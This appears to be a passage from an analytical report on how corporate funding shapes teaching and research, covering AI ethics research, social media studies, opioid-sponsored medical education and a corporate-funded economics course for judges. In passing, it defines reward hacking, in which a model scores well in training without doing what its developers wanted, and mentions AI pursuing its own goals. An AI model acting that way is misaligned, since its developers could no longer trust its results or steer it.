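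| Confinement | Topics disappear from drafts after the company comments, and similar courses without a company keep them | The course covers the sponsor's own failures and the option of not using its products, or similar courses without a company have the same gaps |

Drafts and emails are the best evidence of this kind. In the Partnership's case, Ochigame could report what the draft contained, who objected and what the staff then changed, none of which would have been visible in a finished statement. The equivalent for a course would be a record of what happened when a scholar proposed a session on refusing to deploy a system. UNESCO and LG could settle many of the doubts about their course by publishing such a record.

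Evidence against ethics washing is also stronger when the sponsor has to give something up. The Partnership's extra sentence about hearings required almost no sacrifice from its members. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) quotes a book's account of a conference on competition policy that Google planned, to which it invited a "token Google critic" for a semblance of balance. One critical reading on a syllabus may therefore be weak evidence. A case study of a product that the sponsor still sells, written by someone the sponsor did not choose, would be much stronger.

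### Who pays for research on AI ethics

A company can influence a course without contacting the teacher. Teachers build lessons from published papers, tools and case studies, so if company money affects what researchers study, it also affects what teachers can choose from. Several groups of researchers have measured the money or the research topics, but none could measure motives, so their results are mainly about confinement.

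Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science research professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Forty-nine of them had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. The professors' websites gave enough information about 33, of whom 19 (58%) had at some point received grants or awards from one of 14 technology companies. The funding of the other 16 is unknown, so the true share of all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. When funding for graduate study and past jobs, including internships, were also counted, 32 of the 33 had a tie to one of the companies.

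Among professors at the four universities whose funding was known, company money was as common for AI researchers in general as for those who studied ethics. Of the 83 who worked on AI, 48 had received it, which is also 58%. This suggests that companies fund AI research in general, and there is no sign that they singled out ethics researchers. That counts against a deliberate plan to buy off ethicists, but it also means that ethics research is no more independent than the rest of the field.

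The paper's title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists, and the comparison with tobacco runs through its argument. In 1954, soon after popular articles had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those protecting public health. They set up a committee to pay independent scientists, and by 1986 its successor was boasting of $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, turning down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and supporting projects on basic cancer science or on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical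 schools that had taken the money.

Tobacco money therefore bought publicity and probably delay, and it also narrowed research. A scientist could do honest work on tumour biology with a tobacco grant and still help keep attention away from cigarettes.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of comparing technology companies to tobacco companies. Scholars know what tobacco companies intended because litigation opened their files, but they have no such files for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about intent. They also note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of an algorithm are harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. Critical researchers often need data that only the companies hold, so they may have to accept a conflict of interest to do critical work at all. Abdalla and Abdalla explain that they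 meant the comparison to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early versions could not see how funding might sway research. That reaction may have persuaded some readers, but it is not evidence about technology companies.

The study measured ties and did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. A grant received ten years ago may have had no effect on a professor's work, and a company may have given it because it admired research already under way. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, which would count as a tie under the paper's broader definition, but this does not seem to have softened his criticism.

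### What companies' own researchers study

Few companies publish research on responsible AI. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, 2024) summarises a study of more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations from 2010 to 2022. Of 1,771 companies with at least one American AI patent, 3.3% engaged meaningfully in responsible AI research. Of the 519 that published any AI research, 11.2% did. Both percentages come to about 58 companies, so the second is higher only because it excludes companies that published no AI research.

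The companies that did take part in responsible AI research focused on technical advances and market-driven topics, while universities wrote more about ethics, social implications and human rights. Patents cited only 88 of the companies' responsible AI papers, compared with more than 7,500 of their conventional AI papers.

The patent figures probably understate how much companies use this research, since a team can test its model for bias without patenting anything. The summary doesn't give the total number of responsible AI papers that companies wrote, so readers can't tell what share the 88 represent. Counting peer-reviewed articles also misses work that companies publish on their own websites, and the data end in 2022, before most of today's AI products existed. Still, the low numbers count somewhat against the accusation that companies publish ethics research for show. If publishing it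 were a cheap way to look responsible, more than 58 companies would probably have done it, unless they found it cheaper to pay universities for it.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) at the AI Disclosures Project, a research group based at the Social Science Research Council in New York, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from the leading generative AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. The team used OpenAI's models to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic.

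Company research increasingly focused on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, both done before release. Attention to bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues report that only university researchers now study ethics and bias. The team also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI in use could do serious harm. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched any of these areas.

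The gap between companies and universities is therefore small overall but varies a lot by area. The table gives matching papers per 1,000, calculated from the study's counts, which credit each institution by its share of a paper's authors.

| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
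| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their publications to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. This is roughly what one would expect from confinement. An invented fact is a deployable risk because it is a product fault that customers complain about and engineers can reduce, while misinformation mainly harms people who never bought the product. But the two groups hardly differ on persuasion and addiction, the topics one would expect companies to be most reluctant to study. Universities also published almost nothing on hiring, so a teacher looking for recent research on generative AI in recruitment would have found little from either group.

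These numbers depend on a crude method. A paper about "patients" that never mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance would not have counted as medical. The persuasion category includes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. This has little to do with manipulating users. Some of the company counts are below ten, so a few missed papers could change the ratios. The study also can't include unpublished company research. Outside researchers rarely see records of how people use AI products, which may explain why the universities' share is so low.

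In the study's figures, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). Strauss and colleagues attribute the emphasis on work before release partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common in these companies, that the gravest danger comes from the models themselves. If they are right, the companies' researchers spend much of their time on two risks missing from all three course outlines compared earlier, dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals. Those courses involved LG and IBM, which Strauss and colleagues did not study, but the mismatch suggests that course planners do not simply pass on whatever company researchers work on.

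### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most careful evidence on company ties comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for signs that any of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand, and counted only those recent enough for the journals' rules to require disclosure.

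Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties for 49% of the articles they studied, but a reader could have identified only 20% from the articles themselves. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. These figures are probably too low. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data.

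In other ways, the method counts ties broadly. It marks a whole article if one author has a tie, so half of the articles can be marked even though only 21% of authors have ties. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and writing a paper with a company scientist is a weaker connection than taking the company's money. A grant from Microsoft counted as a tie even if the article was about Twitter.

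A third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a recent company tie, and about 30% of the 82 reviewers who allowed the journals to name them also had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these rates that at most one article in five had no company tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named, which may not be true.

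For teaching, it matters most which topics have industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cited. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The misinformation research often tests whether individuals pass on false headlines. These two areas frame the problem differently. Blaming careless users for the spread of false news suggests educating them, while blaming the platform's design suggests changing the product.

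Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim that company money caused this pattern. Companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or they may have chosen researchers whose work already suited them. Selection alone would be enough to produce the pattern. Suppose 50 researchers study careless users and 50 study platform design, and a company funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. If funded researchers publish two papers a year and the others publish one, the first group will publish 90 papers a year and the second 60. Users would then be the subject of 60% of the papers, although the field is evenly divided and nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

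But a larger share of papers doesn't guarantee more influence on other researchers. There were nearly twice as many articles on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but each received about half as many academic citations, so the two topics had similar totals. Public attention, including news coverage, went mostly to the misinformation articles. A teacher who relied on citations might find a balanced set of readings, while one who relied on the news would hear more about careless users.

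None of this shows that the articles with industry ties were wrong. Comparisons in medicine, nutrition and other fields have repeatedly found that research with industry links tends to favour the industry, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared only broad topics. They did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favourable to industry on the same question. They also declared, in unusual detail, their own connections to three of the four companies whose influence they set out to measure. Microsoft has given money and computing credit to a university centre that two of them are affiliated with, and Google and Meta paid for those two researchers' accommodation at conferences.

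## What happened when drug companies paid for medical teaching?

Drug companies have paid for doctors' teaching for decades, so medicine has evidence that AI ethics mostly lacks. Researchers have studied what company-funded courses contain, what people remember from them and what doctors prescribe afterwards. Most of the work on content and learning concerns opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers such as morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. Researchers turned to opioid teaching because overdoses had killed so many people, and their findings may therefore not hold for a sponsored course on, say, skin conditions.

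### How much companies pay

Practising doctors take accredited courses, known as continuing medical education (CME), to keep their knowledge and licences current. Providers of these courses in the United States took in $3.85 billion in 2025, according to ACCME (2026), their national accrediting body. Of that, 54% came from registration fees, 22% ($842 million) from commercial support, and 22% ($847 million) from advertising and exhibition stands.

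In 2015, commercial support supplied a larger share of income (28%), and advertising and exhibits supplied a smaller share (16%). Together they have supplied 42% to 45% of income every year since. Not every exhibitor sells drugs, though, and renting a stand gives a company less influence over a lecture than paying for the lecture does.

Companies tend to support the teaching activities with the largest audiences. Only 7% of activities had commercial support in 2025, but they accounted for 22% of doctors' attendances. The average supported activity drew 273 doctors, and the average unsupported one drew 76. The share of activities with support therefore understates how often doctors attend sponsored teaching.

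Figures for other countries are rougher. At a 2015 conference, Klaus Lieb of the German Medical Association's drug commission estimated the drug companies' share of accredited CME worldwide at about a third (Simper, 2016, *Cologne Consensus Conference*).

### A pain course in Toronto

The fullest account of what a sponsored course taught comes from the University of Toronto. From 2004, its second-year medical students took a compulsory week-long course on pain with students of dentistry, nursing, pharmacy and other health professions. Navindra Persaud took the course as a student and thought it was appropriate. After qualifying, he looked again at the lectures on pain drugs and described them in *Questionable content of an industry-supported medical school lecture series* (Persaud, 2013).

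A university centre for pain research and education ran the week. Companies that sell opioids gave at least C$117,000 towards developing the sessions between 2002 and 2006. The lecturer on pain drugs came from outside the faculty and was on the speakers' bureaus of some of the same companies, their lists of doctors available to give talks. The course manual and lecture notes did not mention this, and the manual named the course's funders only in some years.

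The lectures used a version of the World Health Organization's pain ladder, a treatment chart in which doctors start with mild drugs and move to stronger ones only if the pain continues.

| Step | Original WHO ladder | Ladder in the Toronto lectures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-opioids | Aspirin, paracetamol | Paracetamol, aspirin, anti-inflammatory drugs |
| 2. Weak opioids | Codeine | Tramadol, codeine, oxycodone |
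| 3. Strong opioids | Morphine | Hydromorphone, morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl, methadone, buprenorphine |

The WHO named only a few drugs, and a teacher could reasonably add others, but oxycodone does not belong on step 2 because it is at least one and a half times as potent as morphine. A doctor who relied on this chart might give it to a patient whose pain called for codeine. The chart also listed oxycodone on step 3, where it does belong, so a reviewer checking for it among the strong opioids would have found it.

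The rest of the teaching also favoured opioids. Every patient in the case discussions ended up with an opioid prescription. One slide quoted an article in a Canadian medical journal as finding "strong consistent evidence" that opioids relieve chronic pain, but the quoted sentence does not appear in the article. The article warned that most trials were too short to reveal long-term harms or abuse. Another slide stated that nobody had shown that opioids directly damage organs when taken as directed. The lecturer cited no studies of addiction, misuse or death, but did cite one that linked paracetamol, which is not an opioid, to heart problems.

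Students could also take home a free reference book that listed oxycodone among the weak opioids. Purdue, which made the oxycodone drug OxyContin, had paid for the book. In 2007, Purdue pleaded guilty in the United States to misleading marketing of OxyContin. According to the facts agreed in that case, some employees had decided not to correct doctors' common but mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine.

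Adverse effects were on the programme, so a list of topics would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who checked the outline against a list of topics, as in the comparison of AI ethics courses with the MIT list, would have credited the lectures with covering adverse effects.

The university didn't catch it either, although a curriculum committee reportedly reviewed the course every year. The course won a teaching award, and its organisers regarded the companies' money as philanthropy and did not believe it had affected the content. In 2010, after senior officials heard about the concerns, the university began to disclose speakers' conflicts of interest and stopped handing out the book. The lectures still ran again that year with similar content, and the faculty dropped the lecturer only after that.

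Former students waited longer for a correction. When Persaud's article came out in 2013, the University of Toronto had just told almost 1,400 of them to disregard the material on oxycodone, according to Global News' *Patient safety may have been put at risk by U of T*. By then, some had been treating patients for years.

The lecturer denied that Purdue had influenced him. "I had total control over what the content was," he told Global News, adding that he had taught the students for free and had drawn on his own practice and the best knowledge of the time. He may well be right about his own motives. His mistakes nearly all favoured opioids, so carelessness doesn't explain them, but a sincere enthusiast for opioids would have made the same ones. A company can get the lecture it wants without editing it, by supporting someone who already believes in its drug.

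Persaud had no matched unsponsored course to compare with this one, so we can't tell from this case how much the money mattered. He also acknowledged that nobody had shown harm to any patient. The university did have teachers without ties to drug companies who could have given the lectures.

### Safety courses that opioid makers had to fund

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later tried to use company money to address the problem by requiring the makers of long-acting opioids, which release the drug slowly, to pay for accredited courses on safe prescribing. Approved providers taught the courses, and the FDA issued a blueprint for the content. The companies were supposed to have no role beyond paying.

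Goodwin, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Increase your Confidence in Opioid Prescribing*, analysed all the online courses that the manufacturers' consortium funded under this scheme. They watched every course several times in 2018 and sorted the recurring messages into ten themes. They judged all ten at least somewhat out of line with federal guidelines and the FDA's goals. The themes included claims that opioids are an appropriate treatment for chronic pain, that tolerance to them is normal and even beneficial, and that no group of patients is always unsuitable for them.

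Two other themes resemble the narrowing that critics of AI ethics courses describe. One was that screening and monitoring tools are effective at preventing opioid problems. The other was that addiction and death result from misuse or from street drugs such as heroin, not from prescriptions. Together they imply that a doctor can deal with the risk of addiction by giving the patient a questionnaire and then writing the prescription, and they shift responsibility from the prescriber to the patient. A doctor who accepted both would have little reason to ask whether to prescribe an opioid at all.

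Goodwin and colleagues did not analyse unsponsored courses in the same way, and those courses may have taught some of the same things, since many doctors believed them by 2018. The researchers also looked only at online courses, and they had to judge what counted as a theme. One of them, Adriane Fugh-Berman of Georgetown University, is a long-standing critic of drug companies' marketing. The themes may still be right, but they would be more convincing if a second team with no settled view of the industry also found them.

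However, the teachers of a course that Boston University runs under the scheme treated doctors' own habits as part of the problem, even though opioid manufacturers paid for the course. Its slides, in SCOPE of Pain (2025), disclose the manufacturers' grant and describe the content as "dictated by" the FDA's blueprint. In a separate presentation on the FDA's website, Boston University School of Medicine listed "overreliance" on opioids among the gaps in practice that led it to teach the subject. The same list includes doctors' failure to sort patients by their risk of misuse, so screening is part of the answer in this course too. An emphasis on screening therefore can't by itself be a sign of the sponsors' influence.

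### A side effect the sponsor could treat

Australia has the broadest record of what sponsored events were about. From 2011 to 2015, the drug industry's trade association there required its members to report every event they sponsored for health professionals. *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* (Grundy, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2021) identified 3,411 events on pain that three opioid manufacturers had sponsored. Mundipharma, which belongs to the Sackler family, sponsored 96% of them. The family also owned Purdue.

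Only 95 of the 3,411 descriptions (3%) mentioned an adverse effect or a safety concern, and 83 of those mentioned constipation. Eleven events were about addiction. During these years Mundipharma was promoting a new tablet combining oxycodone with naloxone, which eases the constipation that opioids cause. The harm mentioned most often was therefore one that the company's new tablet was meant to reduce. In May 2015, for example, it paid A$4,540, or about A$189 a head, for a restaurant dinner on "Chronic Pain & Constipation" for 24 general practitioners and nurses. The dinner counted towards the doctors' professional development.

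In 2019 the Australian regulator fined Mundipharma A$302,400 over its promotion of the tablet, which it had presented as a core part of managing chronic pain in people without cancer.

These figures come from short descriptions, often only a title, so a talk called "chronic pain" could have spent an hour on addiction. About a third of the descriptions were too vague to classify. Leaving those out raises the share that mentioned an adverse effect to only 4%, and the share about addiction to 0.5%. Grundy and colleagues compared events for doctors with events for nurses, so they couldn't say how often independent events dealt with addiction. Hospitals and professional bodies organised some of the events, and the companies reported that they had no part in the content of those.

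Litigation has made many of the opioid makers' internal files public, so researchers can search them for evidence of what the companies intended. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* (Haddock, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) uses these files to study a coalition that the drug company Janssen set up in 2011. Nine of its 19 original members were Janssen employees. The coalition prioritized the "epidemic of pain" over the "epidemic of addiction", and an outreach team was to produce educational materials for health professionals and the public. One theme of those materials was that fear of addiction distracted people from the larger problem of badly managed pain.

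In this case the problem framing was deliberate. Many people live with badly treated pain, so the coalition could draw doctors' attention to that problem and away from the other without inventing anything. Haddock and colleagues found that it went further. For example, its members published a review of pain treatment in the military and declared no conflicts of interest, although one worked for Janssen and the others consulted for it. However, the coalition was a marketing effort, and its files don't show that a sponsor dictated the content of an accredited course.

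### What readers remembered

Evidence on learning is much more limited. The closest test is a pilot study, *Continuing Medical Education and the Marketing of Fentanyl for Breakthrough Pain* (Infeld, Bell and colleagues, 2019). Breakthrough pain is a sudden flare on top of steadier pain. The drug company Cephalon, later part of Teva, sold fast-acting fentanyl for it in people with cancer. According to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Teva and Allergan Documents* (2024), Cephalon's internal documents show that it used a "pain is pain" message to encourage doctors to prescribe the drug for other patients too. The company also courted pain specialists more than cancer specialists and ran various medical education programmes.

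Infeld and colleagues randomly assigned 38 people to read either an online continuing medical education module about opioids for pain, funded by a manufacturer of fentanyl products, or a text on the same subject without industry funding. They then asked 23 of the readers to list the key messages, and counted certain words in both texts. The table combines the paper's abstract with a longer summary of the study by Mad in America, a web magazine critical of conventional psychiatry.

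| | Industry-funded text | Text without industry funding |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "breakthrough pain" | 55 | 1 |
| Uses of "death" | 0 | 26 |
| Readers who listed opioid abuse or addiction as a key message | 3 of 11 | 8 of 12 |
| Readers who noted that it was unclear how well opioids work | 0 of 11 | 9 of 12 |

(The abstract gives the first group of readers as 12, but 11 fits the total of 23.)

If the two texts had the same effect, chance would still produce a gap as wide as the one on addiction about one time in ten. A proper repeat of the study could be small, since about 25 readers in each group would usually be enough to confirm a gap of that size. The difference over how well opioids work is much clearer, because chance would almost never produce it.

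The researchers looked for a module on breakthrough pain without industry funding to use as a comparison, but opioid makers had paid for all of them. The researchers instead used a clinical guideline from a society of pain specialists. A guideline weighs up evidence, so it should mention death more often than a module about one kind of pain. The society's members also treat pain with injections and similar procedures, so they may have had their own reasons to be cautious about opioids. The study therefore shows that readers repeated the emphasis of the text they had read, but it can't show how much of the difference between the texts came from the sponsor.

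The readers also answered straight after reading. Nobody asked them again a month later, when other courses and colleagues could have influenced them, or checked whether they would think of addiction when a patient asked for a repeat prescription. Some of the readers were research assistants, who do not prescribe.

The readers of the industry-funded module improved more than the others on one measure, the multiple-choice test that came with it. This is unsurprising, because the people who wrote the module also wrote the test to match it, but course providers commonly use such tests to show that people have learned something. None of the module's readers had picked up any doubt about whether opioids work. A company that writes both a course and its exam could report excellent results while its learners missed the most serious risk.

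There was no independent module on breakthrough pain to compare, so doctors who wanted CME credit for learning about it apparently had to learn from a company that sold a treatment. Sponsors had influenced which subjects had courses at all, which limits what doctors learn more fundamentally than bias within a course does.

### What doctors prescribed afterwards

Researchers have studied what doctors prescribe more often than what they learn, because prescribing leaves records. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, Orlowski and Wateska (1992) tracked two drugs whose makers had flown doctors to sunny resorts, with all expenses paid, for symposia about them. Both drugs were used only in hospitals, so the researchers could follow them through the pharmacy's stock records, from 22 months before each symposium to 17 months after it.

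Average use of the first drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the second from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals across the country did not follow the same pattern. The researchers also interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium, and most of those who went believed that such a trip would not change what they prescribed.

These are large effects, but the study can't separate the effect of the lectures from that of the holiday. The talks might have persuaded the doctors, or the doctors might have felt grateful for the trip or had the drug's name fresh in their minds. Only persuasion would be an effect of teaching. The study covers just two drugs, and stock records don't show whether the additional patients benefited.

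*Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Wazana, 2000) reviewed 29 studies of contact between doctors and drug companies. Company-sponsored continuing medical education (CME) gave more prominence to the sponsor's drugs than other CME did, and doctors who attended it went on to prescribe more of them. A German guideline on antibiotics, *Strategies to enhance rational use of antibiotics in hospital*, cites earlier research of this kind and puts the increase at 5.5% to 18.7%. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who wrote 40 prescriptions a month for a drug would write about two to seven more.

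Reviews in this field repeat each other's numbers, so they offer less independent evidence than their length suggests. Fickweiler and colleagues (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, report a threefold increase in the use of two drugs after a sponsored trip, a figure that appears to come from Orlowski and Wateska's 1992 study. The German guideline gives a 4.5- to 10-fold increase for sponsored travel, well above either increase measured in that study. It also describes CME as the company activity with the biggest effect, although its figure for travel is far larger.

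*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful of the later reviews. It included 19 studies of sales visits, gifts and industry-funded continuing medical education, all in high-income countries. In 15 of them, contact with companies was consistently associated with worse prescribing, such as unjustified increases. Only one study assessed doctors' knowledge and only one their beliefs, so there is little evidence on whether company contact changed how doctors thought. None assessed patient outcomes.

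Only some kinds of contact with drug companies seem to affect which drugs doctors request. Fickweiler and colleagues found that doctors who ate company-paid lunches or dinners were not significantly more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drug. Doctors who took money to attend symposia did ask more often, even after researchers adjusted for many other differences between them. The German guideline gives an odds ratio of 7.9 for sponsored travel, meaning the odds of such a request were about eight times as high. But the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 55.6, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

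### Doctors choose which events to attend

Most of these studies share a weakness. In *Uncertain Diagnosis*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that doctors who go to company events may already want to change what they prescribe. Suppose that 20 of 200 doctors have decided to try a new drug. Fifteen of them attend a sponsored evening about it, along with 15 doctors who have no such plans. Even if the evening persuades nobody, half of those who attended will start prescribing the drug, compared with 3% of those who stayed away. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest a large effect even though the evening had none.

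Companies also make it harder to tell whether their events change prescribing, because they choose whom to invite. They have reason to prefer doctors who treat many suitable patients, and they tend to hold events when they are also sending out sales representatives. Grundy and colleagues recount an American study in which doctors who had received payments from opioid makers, including meals and speakers' fees, made 9.3% more opioid claims the following year than doctors who had not. The payments may not explain all of that difference, since a company looking for speakers would naturally approach doctors who already liked its product.

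The 1992 study is less exposed to this objection because it compared use of the same drugs before and after the symposia, rather than comparing doctors who went with those who didn't. Still, if doctors were already becoming interested in the drugs, use might have risen without the trip. The comparison with national figures makes that less likely but can't rule it out, since the companies may have invited doctors at hospitals where interest was growing. A convincing test would randomly choose who attended from a list of doctors who all wanted to go.

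According to the same critique, researchers have mostly studied promotion where it could only do harm. If a sponsored course taught doctors to prescribe an effective drug they had neglected, the sponsor's sales would also rise, and patients would be better off. Counting prescriptions can't distinguish this from a course that raises sales but harms patients. Extra opioid prescribing is a worry because the drugs' harms are well known, but extra prescribing of many other drugs may be neutral or good.

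Drug companies seem to think that funding medical courses benefits them. According to Mad in America, Infeld and colleagues quote an anonymous drug company executive who described contributions to continuing medical education (CME) as "commercial decisions" whose return may be "subtle, nonbranded, or indirect". One executive's opinion is weak evidence of an effect. But companies have spent more than $690 million a year on American CME since 2015, and they would probably not keep doing so unless they saw some return, even if it was mostly goodwill.

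### Can doctors tell when a course is biased?

Defenders of industry support often point out that doctors are trained to be sceptical and do not feel manipulated. Surveys partly support this. In 2004, researchers asked 1,130 people at four American courses run by the Mayo Clinic whether industry-supported continuing medical education tends to favour the supporting companies. A small majority, 53%, said it did not, and the rest either said it did or had no opinion.

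In *Chinese physician perceptions regarding industry support of continuing medical education programs* (2019), Stephenson, Qian and colleagues asked doctors at a kidney conference in Hangzhou the same questions. Of those who replied, 46% believed that industry-supported courses were biased, but 68% preferred to attend one and only 5% preferred an unsupported course. Their preference makes sense if they were choosing between a subsidised course and one they couldn't afford. The survey had a response rate of 24%, and most of those who replied were kidney specialists under 41, so its results can't be generalised to all Chinese doctors. The conference also used industry money for meals and travel, so it may have attracted doctors who didn't mind industry support.

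The best argument for company support is that it gives more doctors access to teaching, and the Toronto lecturer made it too. If drug companies are not to influence future doctors, he told Global News, "then someone has to pay for that education". Without commercial support, American providers would have had to find another $842 million in 2025 or offer less. Some courses would probably have survived by charging higher fees, which doctors in the United States could usually afford, but doctors on low pay or far from a teaching hospital might have gone without.

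People can be influenced without feeling it. Most of the doctors in the resort study expected no effect on themselves, yet use of both drugs more than doubled. In Infeld and colleagues' pilot, some readers were asked to guess whether their text was the industry-funded one. According to Mad in America's summary, seven of 14 guessed correctly, the number expected by chance. The sample is too small to prove that nobody can tell, but the guesses don't suggest that readers recognised the sponsor's text.

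Omissions are particularly hard to notice because they leave readers no doubtful sentence to check. Someone who read only the industry-funded text would have seen "breakthrough pain" 55 times without any cue that death had been left out. They would have needed the other text or prior knowledge to see the gap, and the students in Toronto, who were new to the subject, had neither. Sponsorship is therefore riskier for beginners than for specialists, who know what a fuller course would contain.

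Providers still judge their courses mainly by learners' opinions. American providers assessed learners' competence in 95% of activities in 2025, but ACCME's figures show that 82% of those assessments relied at least partly on subjective measures, such as learners' ratings of themselves. Providers objectively measured learners' performance, for example by observing them, in only 7% of all activities, and patients' health in 2%. A sponsored course would pass most of these assessments if its learners felt satisfied and confident, even if they were unaware of a serious risk.

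## Did corporate-funded courses change how judges decide?

Judges sign their decisions and usually explain them, so researchers can compare a judge's decisions before and after a course, as others compared hospitals' use of two drugs before and after the resort symposia. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) does this for an economics course that corporations and pro-business foundations helped fund. Almost half of America's working federal judges had taken it by the early 1990s. The study does more than most of the research on doctors to account for the fact that people choose which courses to attend.

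### A course on Key Largo

The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami in 1974. The centre promoted law and economics, an approach that assesses legal rules by their costs, benefits and effects on incentives. Under this approach, for example, a company is careless only if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm.

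In November 1976, 19 judges came to a club on Key Largo, Florida, for the centre's first Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which lasted two and a half weeks. A former director of the centre recalls in *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) that the instructors sat at different tables at weekday meals to steer the conversation towards economics. Classes ran six days a week and sometimes ended after ten at night. The centre paid all the judges' expenses, and they could bring their families. The course ran until 1998 and never lasted less than two weeks.

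Manne told a historian that he raised money by writing to 11 major corporations and relating the course "heavily to antitrust", the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Within a few weeks ten of them had given $10,000 each, and the eleventh soon did too. By 1980 there were 105 corporate contributors, among them Exxon, Ford and General Electric. The Washington Post reported that such companies were almost always before a federal judge somewhere. Neither Butler nor Ash and colleagues describe a donor choosing topics or teachers, so this looks like commercial support without industry co-design. It was still a conflict of interest, because the donors could expect to have cases before judges who had taken the course.

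### Comparing judges with their own colleagues

Federal appeals courts as a whole became more conservative from the late 1970s, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Ash and colleagues instead compared the change in one judge's decisions with the change in a colleague's over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose Judge A takes the course in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, takes it in 1984. A votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before 1980 and in 60% over the next three years. Over the same period, B goes from 45% to 50%. A's rate rose by 20 points and B's by 5, so the estimated effect of the course is the difference, 15 points. Anything that influenced both judges equally, such as a Supreme Court ruling, doesn't affect the estimate. Federal courts mostly assign cases at random, so A and B should also have heard a similar mix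 of cases.

Ash and colleagues limited their main comparisons to judges who took the course at some point. Judges who never went used less economic language to begin with, and their decisions were already changing at a different pace, so they would have been a poor comparison group.

The method still fails if judges signed up just as their views were shifting for other reasons, so the admission rule matters. Manne invited every federal judge and accepted them in the order they applied, whereas drug companies can pick the doctors they invite. According to Butler, Manne wanted to avoid accusations that he recruited judges whom particular donors had targeted, or that he favoured appeals judges over trial judges. From 1977 into the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and latecomers had to wait for another session, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on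 the queue. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were somewhat more likely to attend, but they did not attend noticeably earlier or later than Democratic appointees.

### What changed after the course

Ash and colleagues studied the language of appeals court opinions, votes in appeals cases, and prison sentences in the trial courts. To analyze the opinions, they used software that learns which words tend to occur in similar contexts, and measured how close each opinion's wording was to a list of economic terms. Counting the terms themselves would have revealed little, because judges rarely use textbook terms such as "externalities" (costs that fall on outsiders).

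The table gives the study's main estimates for the five or six years after the course and, where available, for a judge's whole career. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors, and any effect within them is compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Change soon after the course | Plausible range | Change over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions (standard deviations) | +0.36 | +0.10 to +0.61 | +0.03 |
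| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (points) | +16 | +3 to +29 | +17 |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases (points) | +30 | +5 to +56 | +5 |
| Conservative votes in other cases (points) | +6 | −9 to +20 | +3 |
| Any prison sentence, all crimes (points) | +6 | +1 to +12 | – |
| Any prison sentence, non-drug crimes (points) | +8 | +2 to +14 | – |
| Any prison sentence, drug crimes (points) | +5 | −5 to +15 | – |

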